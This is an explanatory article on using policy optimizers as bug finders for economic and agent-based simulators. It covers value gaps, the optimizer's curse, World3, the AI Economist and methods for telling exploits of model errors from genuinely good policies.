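# Using policy optimizers to find and repair errors in simulated agent models

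## What does it mean to use a policy optimizer as a bug finder?

A policy simulator is a computer program that estimates what would happen if a government, firm or other institution changed one of its rules. Its agent model is the part that determines how the simulated people respond to a rule, and the modeler is the person or team that builds and maintains the agent model. Researchers have begun to attach optimization algorithms to such simulators. *LLM Economist* (2025), for example, simulates a population drawn from Census-calibrated income and demographic statistics, uses large language models to play the people, and searches for better US marginal tax rates. The algorithm that runs such a search is the planner. The rule it selects, such as a tax schedule or a way of sharing out funds, is the policy.

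Using a policy optimizer as a bug finder means deliberately using its search to find places where the simulated people behave unlike real ones. The search turns up such places as a side effect of looking for policies with good simulated outcomes. Researchers who evolve digital organisms have seen the same effect for decades, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of their anecdotes, calls it "unintended debugging". The modeler treats a surprisingly good policy as a possible sign of a bug, compares the simulated behaviour behind it with real behaviour, repairs the agent model if the comparison confirms the bug, and runs the search again.

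### Why a planner lands on errors

The value gap of a policy is its simulated outcome minus its real outcome. Written the other way round:

simulated value = real value + value gap

A planner maximizes the left-hand side, which it can do by finding a policy that works better in the world or one with a larger value gap. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two, so an error in a policy's favour raises its score just as a real improvement would. A policy that scores well because of such an error is an exploit. When an error makes a good policy look bad, the search passes over that policy and the error remains. A planner is therefore good at finding overestimates but rarely finds underestimates.

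*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a model can be right 99% of the time and still fail on one crucial step, which an optimizer can learn to visit again and again. The paper studies control tasks, but the argument also applies to models of economies. It proposes judging a simulator by the largest error it makes in estimating any policy's value, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

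They also give the reverse case, an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is a poor statistical copy but has no value gap, because the static doesn't affect any policy's outcome. Whether a difference from reality matters therefore depends on the objective. An agent model that is wrong about what people buy with their after-tax income does no harm if the planner maximizes only income-tax revenue, but a planner that maximizes welfare may be able to exploit the same mistake.

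### A worked example with one tax rate

Suppose that real people earn 100·√(1 − t) when they pay tax at rate t. The modeler has data only from around the current rate, t = 0.30, and makes the simulated people's earnings follow the tangent line at that rate, about 101.6 − 59.8t. The line matches the curve's height and slope at 0.30, so the simulated people pass any ordinary test against the existing data.

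A planner now looks for the tax rate t that raises the most revenue, where revenue is t times income. Simulated revenue peaks at 43.2 when t = 0.85, where simulated people earn 50.8. Real people would earn only 38.7 at that rate, and real revenue would be 32.9. The rate that maximizes real revenue is two thirds, or about 0.67, which raises 38.5.

| Tax rate | Simulated revenue | Real revenue | Value gap |
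|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (current) | 25.1 | 25.1 | 0 |
| 0.67 (true best) | 41.2 | 38.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.85 (planner's choice) | 43.2 | 32.9 | 10.3 |
| 1.00 | 41.8 | 0 | 41.8 |

As the rate rises from 0.67 to 0.85, real revenue falls by 5.6 and the value gap grows by 7.6. Their sum, simulated revenue, rises by 2.0, which is enough to move the planner to the higher rate. The bottom row contains a far more absurd error, in which simulated people earn 41.8 and hand over all of it. The planner does not choose that rate, because simulated revenue there is below the peak. An algorithm that searched for the largest gap, as Dann and colleagues propose, would find this error. A planner finds the errors that raise its objective, which are not necessarily the worst ones.

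An exploit can still be a good policy, because the word only describes why a policy scores well in simulation. At a rate of 0.85, the real treasury would collect 32.9, compared with 25.1 at the old rate of 0.30. A modeler who found the error and went back to the old rate would give up 7.8 in revenue.

### Noise, new policies and thin data

Unlike the values in the example, real estimates contain statistical noise, which produces a value gap of its own. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. The effect grows with the number of options. If all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high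 by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for simulators, with robot control as their setting. Draw n versions of a simulator, each with slightly different physical parameters, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average score of policy θ across them. Let J(θ) be its expected score over all possible versions. Then

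E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

where both maxima run over the available policies. The left side is what the optimizer reports on average, and the right side is the best that any policy can really achieve. The inequality holds because the optimizer chooses after the draw, and so can suit the policy to whichever versions came up. Drawing more versions brings the left side down, on average.

That remedy works against noise, but it would not help in the tax example, where a million more observations around 0.30 would produce the same straight line and the planner would still choose 0.85. The problem there is misspecification, a difference between the agent model and real behaviour that better parameter estimates alone may not remove.

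The Lucas critique gives a general reason to expect a model to be misspecified when a policy is new. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the equations in a model of the economy summarize decisions that people made under the policies of the time. People choose what is best for them given the rules they expect, so changing the rules changes their decisions and therefore the equations. A model can forecast the next quarter well and still be unreliable for predicting the effects of a different policy. Some simulators try to address this by letting their simulated people adapt. *The AI Economist* (2021), in which simulated workers relearn their behaviour as the tax schedule changes, claims not to suffer from the critique. *LLM Economist* claims to mitigate it through periodic votes on who the planner should be. Adaptation is an improvement over fixed equations,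 but simulated people can only adapt within the goals and options that the modeler gave them, and those may be wrong too.

How far a planner can stray before this matters depends on coverage, which is how well the data behind the agent model represent the situations that the planner's policies create. The nearest commercial case is a simulator of customers at Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated customers on about 400 million records, then used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to search for better ways to rank products. The simulated shop resembled the real one most closely when the new ranking policy resembled the old one, so a powerful algorithm could do well in the simulated shop but poorly in the real one. The researchers therefore penalized actions larger than those usual in the historical data. In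 live tests, the policy trained with this penalty produced more sales than the policy trained without it.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy kept close to the old one brings little improvement. People run planners to find rules that nobody has tried, and data are scarcest for those rules. One response is to keep the planner close to rules that the data cover. The bug-finding approach instead lets the planner explore rules with little data and uses what it finds to improve the agent model.

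### Four kinds of fault

What needs repair depends on the sort of error behind the exploit. It helps to separate four.

A coding error makes the program do something the modeler did not intend. For example, a programmer might write a tax rebate that adds money to household accounts but forget to subtract it from the treasury's account. A planner that maximizes household income under a balanced budget would then raise the rebate to the highest value the program accepts. Even careful people miss errors in simulation code. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their article on the optimizer's curse, replacing a set of numbers because the simulation model that produced them contained an error. The corrected numbers showed the same qualitative pattern.

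A parameter error is a wrong number in a correct mechanism. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) simulates the US economy during the COVID-19 pandemic, with states choosing how strictly to restrict business and the federal government choosing subsidies. If the infection rate in such a model is too low, keeping businesses open seems to save jobs with few extra deaths, so a planner will tend to keep them open. However, Trott and colleagues tested their policies in simulation with infection rates set too high and too low, and the results held up over a range of such errors.

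If a model's behavioural rule is wrong, its simulated people will respond to a policy in the wrong way. Lucas's example is the investment tax credit, which lowers a firm's tax bill when it buys equipment. The leading study of the time implicitly assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often intend the credit to be temporary, and a firm that expects it to end will hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas made rough estimates of how much larger the response would be than the permanent-change assumption implies. It was about 4.5 times as large for a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one, and about 7 times as large for a credit that is introduced often but always soon withdrawn.

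Whether a planner would expose this mistake depends on its objective. The rule understates the surge in investment from temporary credits, so a planner designed to increase investment would underrate the credits and probably not use them. A planner required to keep investment steady would rate them as nearly harmless, use them too readily, and so expose the error.

The last kind is a missing response, something real people do that the simulated people cannot. Suppose the simulated people can only decide how many hours to work. Real taxpayers can also rearrange their income to reduce what they owe, a behaviour that *The AI Economist* calls "tax gaming" and says analytical tax models fail to capture. A planner facing people who lack this option will set high rates exactly where real taxpayers would use it to avoid them. The modeler cannot correct this by changing a parameter, because the model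 has no parameter for this behaviour.

These categories overlap, since a missing response can be seen as an extreme case of a wrong rule. The tax example above is an ordinary wrong rule, because no combination of height and slope makes a straight line match that curve.

### The loop

Before the first round, the modeler fits the agent model to whatever data exist. After that the work goes in a circle:

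1. The planner searches the simulator and returns the policy with the highest simulated value.
2. The modeler checks that policy against evidence about real people, for instance from an experiment, a small trial or a past episode, and estimates the value gap. In the tax example, a trial at t = 0.85 would show people earning 38.7 where the agent model has 50.8. If the gap is small, the policy may simply be good.
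3. If the policy is an exploit, the modeler traces it to a fault and repairs the agent model: fixes the code, corrects the parameter, replaces the rule or adds the missing response.
4. The planner searches the repaired simulator, and a new round begins.

The loop can naturally stop at a stable policy, which is one the planner chooses again after the modeler has refitted the agent model to behaviour under that policy. No one seems to have published a run of this whole loop on a large economic simulation. The evidence comes from small behavioural games with real participants, from simulated rule systems and from learned simulators in control tasks, and results from one setting may not hold in another.

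Whether the practice is worth adopting depends on three questions. The first is whether the planner's choices converge or each repair opens the way to another exploit. Even if they converge, the agent model may be accurate under the stable policy but wrong about a better one that the planner no longer evaluates.

Another risk is overfitting to the planner. Each repair uses data from the situations that one algorithm explored, so the simulated people could become accurate for that algorithm's proposals but stay wrong for others. Another planner, or the same one with a different objective, would then find new exploits in the supposedly repaired model.

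The remaining question is how much effort this takes. Every check requires evidence about how people would behave under a rule that may never have existed, and every repair takes the modeler's time and judgment. Nobody can say in advance how many rounds of checking and repair there will be.

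## What has automated search found when turned on simulation models?

Modelers have used search algorithms to look for weaknesses in simulations since at least the 1990s. Some let the algorithm change the model's assumptions, and others let it change the commands sent to the simulation program. A planner changes the policy instead, and it finds different faults even in the same model.

### Changing the assumptions to break a conclusion

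Modelers usually test a model's assumptions by changing one number, rerunning the simulation and checking whether the conclusion still holds. This misses failures that occur only when several numbers change together. A simulated pension fund might stay solvent if investment returns are 10% lower than assumed, or if pensioners live 10% longer, but go bankrupt if both happen. Modelers can't try every combination either, because a model with 54 uncertain numbers, each of which could be low, medium or high, has about 6 × 10²⁵ of them.

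John Miller, in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (1998), proposed giving the job to a search algorithm designed to "break" the model's conclusions. He used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Applied to a model's assumptions, such an algorithm works roughly like this:

1. It generates a set of candidates at random. Each candidate is a complete list of the model's numbers, within ranges that the modeler considers reasonable.
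2. It runs the model with each candidate and scores the result by how far it departs from the original conclusion.
3. It discards the low scorers and makes new candidates by mixing the numbers of high scorers and altering a few at random.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the scores stop rising.

The algorithm needs only a score for each run, so it works on almost any simulation. But it may miss the most damaging combination, so a conclusion that survives the search may still be fragile.

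Miller tried the method on World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of whether population and the economy can keep growing on a finite planet. World3 links population, capital, agriculture, natural resources and pollution. In most of its scenarios, growth overshoots what the planet can support and human welfare falls sharply before 2100. Critics said the model was too sensitive to its inputs. To challenge the prediction that population will fall, a modeler could, for example, score each candidate by the number of people alive in 2100.

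The search found small but powerful nonlinear effects, which Miller presents as possible weak points in the original model. Breaking a conclusion doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the combination of numbers that breaks it may not occur in the real world. But the modeler learns which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and therefore which are worth measuring better.

### Optimizing policy in World3

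Nearly three decades later, Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard ran a planner on World3 in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (2026). They first adjusted 54 of the model's constants to match historical data from 1960 to 2020, then held them fixed and searched for the best policy from 2000 to 2100.

The policy in this case is how the world divides its industrial output. The planner sets the shares that go to agriculture, consumption and services, and industry reinvests the rest. The planner picks a value for each share in each decade after 2000, 30 numbers in all, and the simulation smooths them so that the economy changes gradually.

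Costa-Alves and colleagues gave the planner two objectives: high human welfare, measured by an index of life expectancy, education and income, weighted by population, and a small ecological footprint, meaning the land that people need for farming, cities and industry and for absorbing their pollution. Since people disagree about how to weigh these, the researchers found the whole range of best compromises. The policy with the smallest footprint produces about two-fifths less welfare than the policy with the highest welfare. A policy in between achieves about half of the possible reduction in footprint with more than nine-tenths of the highest welfare. The model's business-as-usual path has lower welfare and a larger footprint than these compromises.

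All the optimized policies invest less in industry than business as usual. As the priority shifts from welfare to footprint, the share of output that industry reinvests falls from about half to almost nothing, and most of the difference goes to consumption.

These policies look good in simulation, but one reason to suspect a model error is that World3 has no mechanism for productivity growth. Costa-Alves and colleagues found that its industrial output per person rises more slowly than the historical record after the 2000s, and they identified the missing mechanism as the cause. If real investment raises productivity and simulated investment doesn't, the model understates the value of industry, and the planner will tend to invest too little in it. This could partly explain the low investment, along with the pollution and land use that industrial growth causes in the model.

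Another suspected fault is a missing response, one of the four faults described earlier, and it came from adding the planner to the model. In the standard version of World3, a food shortage leads society to put more capital into agriculture. Costa-Alves and colleagues disconnected the rules that set each sector's share of capital so that the planner could set the shares instead. Under the policies that shrink industry, food production falls, and life expectancy and population fall with it, but the simulated society no longer shifts capital towards farming in response, as real governments and farmers presumably would.

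A lower population also reduces the footprint, so a policy that shortens lives can score well on that objective. This may not be an exploit, since the simulation may correctly model fewer people needing less land. In that case, the modeler should change the objective and leave the agent model alone.

Nobody can run a trial of a hundred-year plan for the world economy, so the value gaps of these policies are unknown and the suspected exploits remain unconfirmed. Costa-Alves and colleagues say that World3 is too simplified to guide practical environmental policy. They aimed to demonstrate the methods, which proved fast. Fitting the model and tracing all the compromises took about four minutes on one processor core, so for a simulator of this size, the search takes little time compared with the rest of the loop.

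### An error that made every policy look worse

Costa-Alves and colleagues did infer one fault in the model from the planner's results. The stock of nonrenewable resources declines under every optimized policy. They read this as a sign that the model lacks substitution, the switch to other materials or energy sources when one becomes scarce.

This is an unusual error for a planner to expose, because the missing substitution makes the future look worse than it should. The clue was that all the best policies shared a bad outcome. If a planner with wide control over an economy never achieves something that real societies have achieved, the modeler has reason to look for a missing response.

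However, the evidence is weaker than it seems because neither objective directly rewarded the planner for preserving resources. A modeler could also have found the fault without a planner, by reading the equations or comparing them with the data. World3 has a single stock of resources that can only shrink, while real-world proven reserves grew over the historical period because discoveries outpaced extraction.

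### What each search misses

The tax example shows how the two searches differ. In it, simulated earnings follow a straight line, and the planner picks a rate of 0.85 instead of 0.67.

Suppose a modeler uses an algorithm like Miller's to vary how simulated people respond to taxes. The data fix their earnings at the current tax rate, but the search can make the line relating earnings to the tax rate up to 10% steeper or shallower. The revenue-maximizing rate then ranges from 0.79 to 0.93. The planner reported 0.85 without showing how much that result depended on the slope of the line.

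But the search would not discover that 0.85 is worse than 0.67, because the simulated treasury collects more at 0.85 at every slope in the allowed range. The line would have to be at least 15% steeper to reverse the ranking, and a modeler with good data from around 0.30 would have no reason to allow that. The search fails because it can only choose among straight lines, and the response is curved.

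By contrast, the modeler can test the planner's choice by running a trial at a rate of 0.85. Even with the steepest line in the range, simulated people would earn 47.5 at that rate, far more than the 38.7 the trial would show.

Searching over a model's assumptions works better than searching over policies when the model is too pessimistic. If the simulated people overreacted to high taxes, the planner would settle on a low rate, close to the existing data, where a trial might find nothing wrong. Varying the strength of the reaction would show that a much higher rate is best if people react less, so the modeler would know to measure how strongly real people react.

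One assumption in World3 sets how much pollution raises the death rate. Costa-Alves and colleagues found that the 1970–2020 data can't be used to estimate the strength of this effect, because pollution stayed below the level at which it starts to matter in the model. The optimized policies produce pollution peaks of different heights, so their ranking could depend on this unknown strength. The planner keeps the strength fixed, but an assumption search could vary it and test whether the ranking changes.

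A modeler can use both methods in turn, first letting the planner choose a policy and then searching for assumptions under which that policy does badly. Trott and colleagues did part of this by varying the infection rate. A search like Miller's would look for the most damaging combination of errors, including errors that are harmless on their own.

A planner's settings also limit which faults it can find. Costa-Alves and colleagues discount the future at 2% a year, so an outcome in 2090 counts about a sixth as much as the same outcome in 2000. An error that affects only the last decades of the simulation therefore has little effect on a policy's score, and the planner is less likely to find it. Smoothing the policy rules out sudden changes, where Lucas's objection about temporary tax credits would apply most strongly.

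The search method may also affect which faults are found. Costa-Alves and colleagues used algorithms that follow the slope of the objective. These algorithms are fast but require a smooth model, so the team replaced World3's connected straight-line segments with curves and softened its hard limits. Smoothing may hide faults in simulation code, which often occur at a limit or threshold. A genetic algorithm is slower but can search the original program.

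### Searching for a better behavioural rule

Neither search could have corrected the straight line in the tax example, because neither changes the form of the model. Some researchers have let an algorithm change the form too. The Artificial Anasazi model simulates Ancestral Pueblo farmers in what is now the southwestern United States, and researchers can compare its results with the archaeological record. In the original version, households looking for a new farm plot consider only how close it is.

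In *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors*, Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) used an evolutionary search to explore other rules for choosing a plot. Three factors mattered more than closeness: the quality of the land, distance from plots that had failed, and a desire to be near other people. Models with new rules based on these findings were significantly more accurate and more robust than the original. The findings also agree with other archaeological studies of these communities, which makes it less likely that the search found a rule that fit only by chance.

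Of the searches described so far, this one comes closest to repairing an agent model. It depends on a record of what real people did, and the modeler still decides which factors the algorithm may consider. The record covers only the conditions these farmers faced. If a planner proposed a new system of land rights, for example, the simulated farmers would face conditions outside the record, and a rule that explains the past well could fail there.

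### Stress tests in engineering

Engineers use similar searches, but usually to find faults in the system being simulated. In *Combining Genetic Algorithms and Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios in System Models*, Mills, Dabrowski and colleagues (2013) used a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of parameters that make a simulated cloud-computing service fail, so that designers could prevent those failures before deployment.

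In Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, Nathan Lambert proposed using reinforcement learning to find situations that robots handle badly. A robot that sorts objects onto a conveyor belt, for example, might earn a reward for each object it places correctly. A second algorithm would receive the negative of that reward and choose the objects and the belt's speed, so it would learn to make the robot perform poorly. Lambert reports no results of his own, but says a couple of companies told him privately that they already do this. A researcher who commented on the essay questioned whether hard cases are what robots most need to train on, and suggested that covering rare but realistic situations might help more.

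Adaptive stress testing, which Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford has used to find failures of autonomous vehicles, partly addresses that concern. It looks for the most probable sequence of events leading to a failure, so an ordinary accident ranks above a far-fetched one. Modelers of economies could likewise prioritize exploits in policies that a government might adopt.

All these methods are used to find faults in a system on the assumption that its simulator is correct, whereas a modeler who uses a planner to find bugs is looking for faults in the simulator itself. The search alone can't show whether the system or the simulator is at fault. When a simulated robot drops a box, its grip may be too weak or the simulated box may be too slippery, and only a test with a real robot and a real box can show which.

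Researchers have also tested simulators directly. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Fuzz Testing for the Gazebo Robotic Simulator* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes GzFuzz, a program built to find bugs in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Fuzz testing means sending a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures. Gazebo accepts only commands in a strict format, so GzFuzz generates valid ones and uses reinforcement learning to decide which type of command to generate next.

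In less than six months, GzFuzz found 25 different crashes, of which 24 have been fixed or confirmed. In experiments, it found an average of 9.6 different bugs in 12 hours and improved on two existing fuzzers' coverage of Gazebo's code by roughly 239% to 363%. These are the clearest results of any search described here, and they concern coding errors. A crash is easy to recognize, and a developer can confirm the bug by repeating the commands that caused it. By contrast, when simulated taxpayers work too much at a tax rate of 0.85, the program keeps running normally, and the modeler sees only a policy that raises a lot of revenue.

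## How can a modeler tell an exploit from a good policy?

When a planner proposes a tax rate of 0.85, the modeler can't tell from the simulated revenue whether the planner has found a better tax or an error in the agent model. Running the simulator again doesn't help, because the same error would produce the same number. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any procedure that determines whether a program's output is acceptable for a given input, and *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes the lack of automatic oracles as a five-decade barrier to automated test design. A tester can check a calculator against known answers, but the modeler built the simulator because nobody knows how much revenue an untried tax would raise.

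Simulators also differ from reality by design. *On the Validation of Distributed Systems Simulation using Metamorphic Testing* points out that a model simplifies the system it represents, so its results lose some accuracy. A modeler therefore can't treat every discrepancy as a bug. Several checks can partly replace the missing oracle.

### Observing real behaviour

The most direct check is to try the policy on real people, as in the trial at 0.85 in the tax example, because no other check measures the value gap itself.

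A trial can still mislead. People who know that a high tax will last only a year may move income out of that year, and a trial in one town won't show what happens when wages adjust across a country. A trial also provides little evidence about policies very different from the one tested.

If someone has used the policy before, records of its use can replace the trial. Tuli and colleagues describe a tool at Meta that takes logs of users reporting harmful posts, has bots repeat the same steps in a simulation, and checks that the platform responds as it did originally. From more than 3 million records, the tool produced 2,464 candidate tests and kept the 39 most reliable. The method assumes that the human reviewers in the logs made the right decisions. It also needs logs, which usually don't exist for a planner's most interesting proposals because no one has tried them.

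### Comparing simulation runs with each other

In metamorphic testing, the tester states a relation that must hold between the results of different runs and checks whether it does. This doesn't require knowing the right answer. In a tax simulator, splitting one tax bracket into two with the same rate should change nothing. If earnings stay fixed, raising a rebate by 1 for each of 1,000 households should lower the treasury's balance by 1,000. Checking the second relation would expose the rebate error described earlier.

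Facebook has used this method on WW, a simulation in which bots act as users on the company's real platform code, isolated from real users. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the company trains some bots to behave like scammers and searches for platform restrictions that hinder them, so WW has both a simulated population and a planner. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) reports a suite of more than 40 metamorphic tests. A testing bot comments on relevant code changes, and a useful subset of the tests finishes within 20 minutes. Some tests were flaky, meaning they could pass or fail on the same code, but an offline version of the simulation reduced flakiness from about 50% to zero.

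If a relation that should hold fails, there is a fault somewhere, but the modeler learns much less if it holds. The simulated taxpayers in the example earn less as the tax rate rises, as real ones do, so they would pass a test of that relation even though their response is wrong. A check at an extreme tax rate would detect a fault, because people who keep none of their pay should stop working, but the simulated people carry on at a rate of 1.00. This shows that the straight line fails somewhere, although it doesn't show what people would earn at 0.85.

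### Reducing the policy to its essential part

When an input crashes a program, programmers often delete parts of it until they have the smallest input that still causes the crash. A modeler can do the same with a surprising policy:

1. Choose a familiar policy as a baseline and measure how much better the planner's policy scores.
2. Return one part of the planner's policy, such as the rate in one tax bracket, to its baseline value. Let the simulated people adapt, then measure the gain again.
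3. Keep the change if most of the gain survives. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Continue until resetting any remaining part would lose the gain.

With seven tax brackets, this takes at most 28 reruns. The result can depend on the order of the steps, because two brackets may matter only in combination.

The modeler can also separate the arithmetic in a revenue prediction from the assumptions about behaviour. People in the tax example currently earn 83.7, so a rate of 0.85 would raise 71.1 if they kept earning that much. The agent model is needed only to predict how much less they would earn. In the simulation, this response lowers revenue by 27.9, to 43.2. With real people, it would lower revenue by 38.2, to 32.9. The entire value gap of 10.3 therefore comes from the predicted response to the tax, so the modeler should investigate that part of the model.

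Reduction replaces a complicated policy with a narrower claim that is easier to test, such as "high earners will keep working if only this rate changes". It doesn't determine whether the policy is an exploit.

### Rival models and expert review

A modeler can also fit several agent models to the same data and run the policy in each. A curve of the form A·(1 − t)ᵉ, which economists often use for the response to taxes, would fit the data around a tax rate of 0.30 as well as the straight line does, but it gives much lower earnings at 0.85. This disagreement shows that the existing data can't distinguish the two models and that new data near 0.85 would.

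Agreement among models is weaker evidence, because models often omit the same things. If none of them lets people rearrange their income, they may all overestimate the benefits of a tax that encourages people to rearrange it.

Experts can find such omissions. An accountant may immediately see how clients would avoid a proposed tax. Facebook's developers also review changes proposed by its automated search tools. Ahlgren and colleagues say that presenting the changes as recommendations works well because developers keep control over what enters the code.

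An expert's surprise at a policy is poor evidence of an error, since the point of using a planner is to find policies that experts haven't considered. Asking what real people would do that the simulated people can't is more useful, because the answer gives the modeler something specific to test.

### The AI Economist: error or discovery?

The AI Economist shows how hard it can be in practice to tell an exploit from a good policy. Its simulated workers live on a small map, where they gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. The main version has four workers, and the most skilled earns about twice as much per house as the least skilled. The planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the workers share the revenue equally.

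The workers learn by trial and error to earn money without too much effort, while the planner learns which tax rates give the highest score, which in most experiments is equality multiplied by total income. Both learn at the same time, so each keeps changing the problem the other faces. To keep training stable, the 2020 version of *The AI Economist* first trained the workers without taxes, then introduced taxes with a maximum rate that rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

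The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, a standard method for calculating tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In the 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, the improvement was 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. The 2021 version also tested the planner in a simple economy where theory gives the best tax rates, and the planner found nearly the same ones. This checks the planner's search against a known answer, but it doesn't test whether the simulated workers behave like people.

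On average, the 2021 planner set its highest tax rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest just below and above that range. Ordinary schedules rise or fall more steadily. One possible explanation is that the high middle rate collects money from high earners without reducing what they keep from building another house, while the low rate above it encourages them to continue building. The simulation results fit this explanation, since the most skilled worker transferred 46% more to the others than under the alternative tax systems, and incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64% more common.

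Real people might respond to the same incentives, which would make the schedule a discovery. But the least skilled workers also earned 9% more from trading, and trade in this economy depends heavily on one skilled builder's purchases, which is rare in real markets. The researchers say the economies are too complex to explain the schedules intuitively, so an expert would have little to review. A modeler could rerun the comparison without trade to see how much of the gain remains, then test that part with people.

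The workers learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which moved more of their income into brackets with low rates. They did this under the Saez and planner's schedules, but not under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

Real taxpayers also time their income to save tax, but simulated workers may do it to an unrealistic extent. A simulated worker can decide when to do every piece of work, as some business owners can, but most employees have less freedom. Tax records from before and after an announced rate change would show how much income people move. If the simulated workers move too much, the model will tend to underestimate how well schedules that reward shifting would perform, and the planner may reject a good one.

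In 2020 the researchers tested four tax systems with US participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a five-minute version of the game under each system, in random order. Participants received $5 plus a performance bonus of up to $10.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Games played | 57 | 68 |
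| Games analysed | 51 | 60 |
| Outcome reported | Equality × total income | Welfare, weighted towards poorer participants |
| Result for the AI schedule | Similar to Saez, better than no taxes | Better than all three alternatives |

The researchers excluded games with total income below 1,000 coins because connection problems and inactive players had affected some games. Incomes varied widely between games, so they could have missed a real difference from the Saez schedule in the first batch.

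The experiment with real people didn't test the 16% advantage, so it can't show that the advantage disappeared. The 16% came from a planner that could change its rates every year, while the participants faced a fixed schedule that, in simulation, had only been competitive with Saez. The researchers also turned off trading because they couldn't find an interface that people could use easily, so the experiment couldn't test any gain that depended on trade. People also earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the bracket limits by three.

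In the test, people often blocked one another from reaching wood and stone, or trapped other players in corners, while the simulated workers didn't. The researchers suggest that the lack of trading was partly responsible. Training simulated workers in the game without trading would help to test this. If they began to block each other, the rule change could account for much of the difference. If they didn't, the agent model would probably be missing something about people.

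### Good policies that the planner never proposes

All these checks start with a policy that the planner has proposed, which leaves a blind spot for good policies that the model underrates.

Let b be the policy with the best real outcome and c the one that the planner chooses. The planner chose c because its simulated value is at least as high as b's. Since simulated value is real value plus the value gap, it follows that

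real value of b − real value of c ≤ gap of c − gap of b

Even if a trial finds that c has no value gap, the modeler may still lose up to the amount by which the model underrates b.

For example, a shop earns 2 for each item it sells and loses 1 for each item left over. In the simulator, customers want 10 items, but real customers now want 16. The planner orders 10, for a simulated profit of 20, and the shop sells all 10 and earns 20. Ordering 16 would actually earn 32, but its simulated profit is only 14, so the planner never proposes it. The check therefore passes every time, even though the shop earns 12 less than it could.

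A search that maximizes the absolute value gap, as Dann and colleagues propose, covers errors in both directions and would find this one. An order of 10 scores 0 and an order of 16 scores 18. But calculating the score requires the real profit from an order that the shop has never placed, so the search can only cover policies for which real outcomes exist or someone is willing to run a trial. Without real outcomes or a trial, the modeler can search for policies on which two rival models disagree most, in either direction, although this misses errors that the models share.

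### Which real experiments are worth running?

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) studies this problem for a business that manages many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. The simulator was accurate when the business built it, but something unobserved, such as demand, may have changed since. The business can keep its policy, refit the simulator to data from that policy, try other actions across all units, or run a limited experiment on some of them.

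They prove that refitting can fail however often the business does it. In their example there are two actions, and the simulator initially favours the first. The result of the first action never changes, so the data always match the simulator. Meanwhile, the result of the second improves by D in every period in which the business uses the first, and overtakes it at time T₀. A business that switches at a later time s gains D·(s − T₀) in each remaining period. If T is the last period, the best time to switch is about halfway between T₀ and T, and the total gain is roughly

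D · ((T + 1 − T₀) / 2)²

Doubling the time after T₀ makes the loss from never switching about four times as large.

However, an experiment costs money without improving the decision if conditions have stopped changing and every version of the hidden conditions that fits the data leads to the same best policy. Experiments can be worthwhile in two situations. In the first, the data fit several possibilities that call for different policies, the current policy is wrong, and the experiment can identify the right one. In the second, conditions are still changing and refitting lags behind. The first situation suggests that a modeler with several rival models should test where their disagreement would change the choice of policy.

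Searching for a hidden change also unavoidably loses some reward. Suppose each trial of a different action loses at least p when nothing has changed. A method that raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a real change with probability β must then lose at least p·(1 − α − β) on average when nothing has changed. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, this minimum is 0.75p. A strict limit on the reward lost to experiments therefore also limits the chance of finding an error.

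Parikh and colleagues tested the strategies on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When ordering too much was cheap, no strategy improved on the old policy by more than about 3%. Experiments helped most when mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at many machines. Where the data from the old policy were least informative about the change, the main experimental strategy improved on that policy by a median of 72%, compared with 51% for refitting alone. If nothing had changed, the experiments usually lost about 2% of the old policy's value, while two algorithms that explored across all machines lost between 16% and 96%.

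The simulator was useful for deciding whether to experiment and estimating the cost, but not for choosing between experiments. Where experiments helped most, picking them at random worked about as well as ranking them by simulated gain. A modeler could likewise reserve some trials for policies chosen without regard to their simulated value, including some the planner rejected.

These results are for a business whose units don't affect one another, but taxpayers do. In the 2021 AI Economist, raising the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the earnings of the two least skilled workers, who never earned that much. The skilled builder bought fewer materials from them, and prices fell. If a trial raised the tax for a random sample of people in one market, this effect would also change the results for everyone else in that market. To measure the effect, the modeler would need a much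 larger experiment that changes the tax in some entire markets and compares them with others.

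## How is an agent model repaired after an exploit is found?

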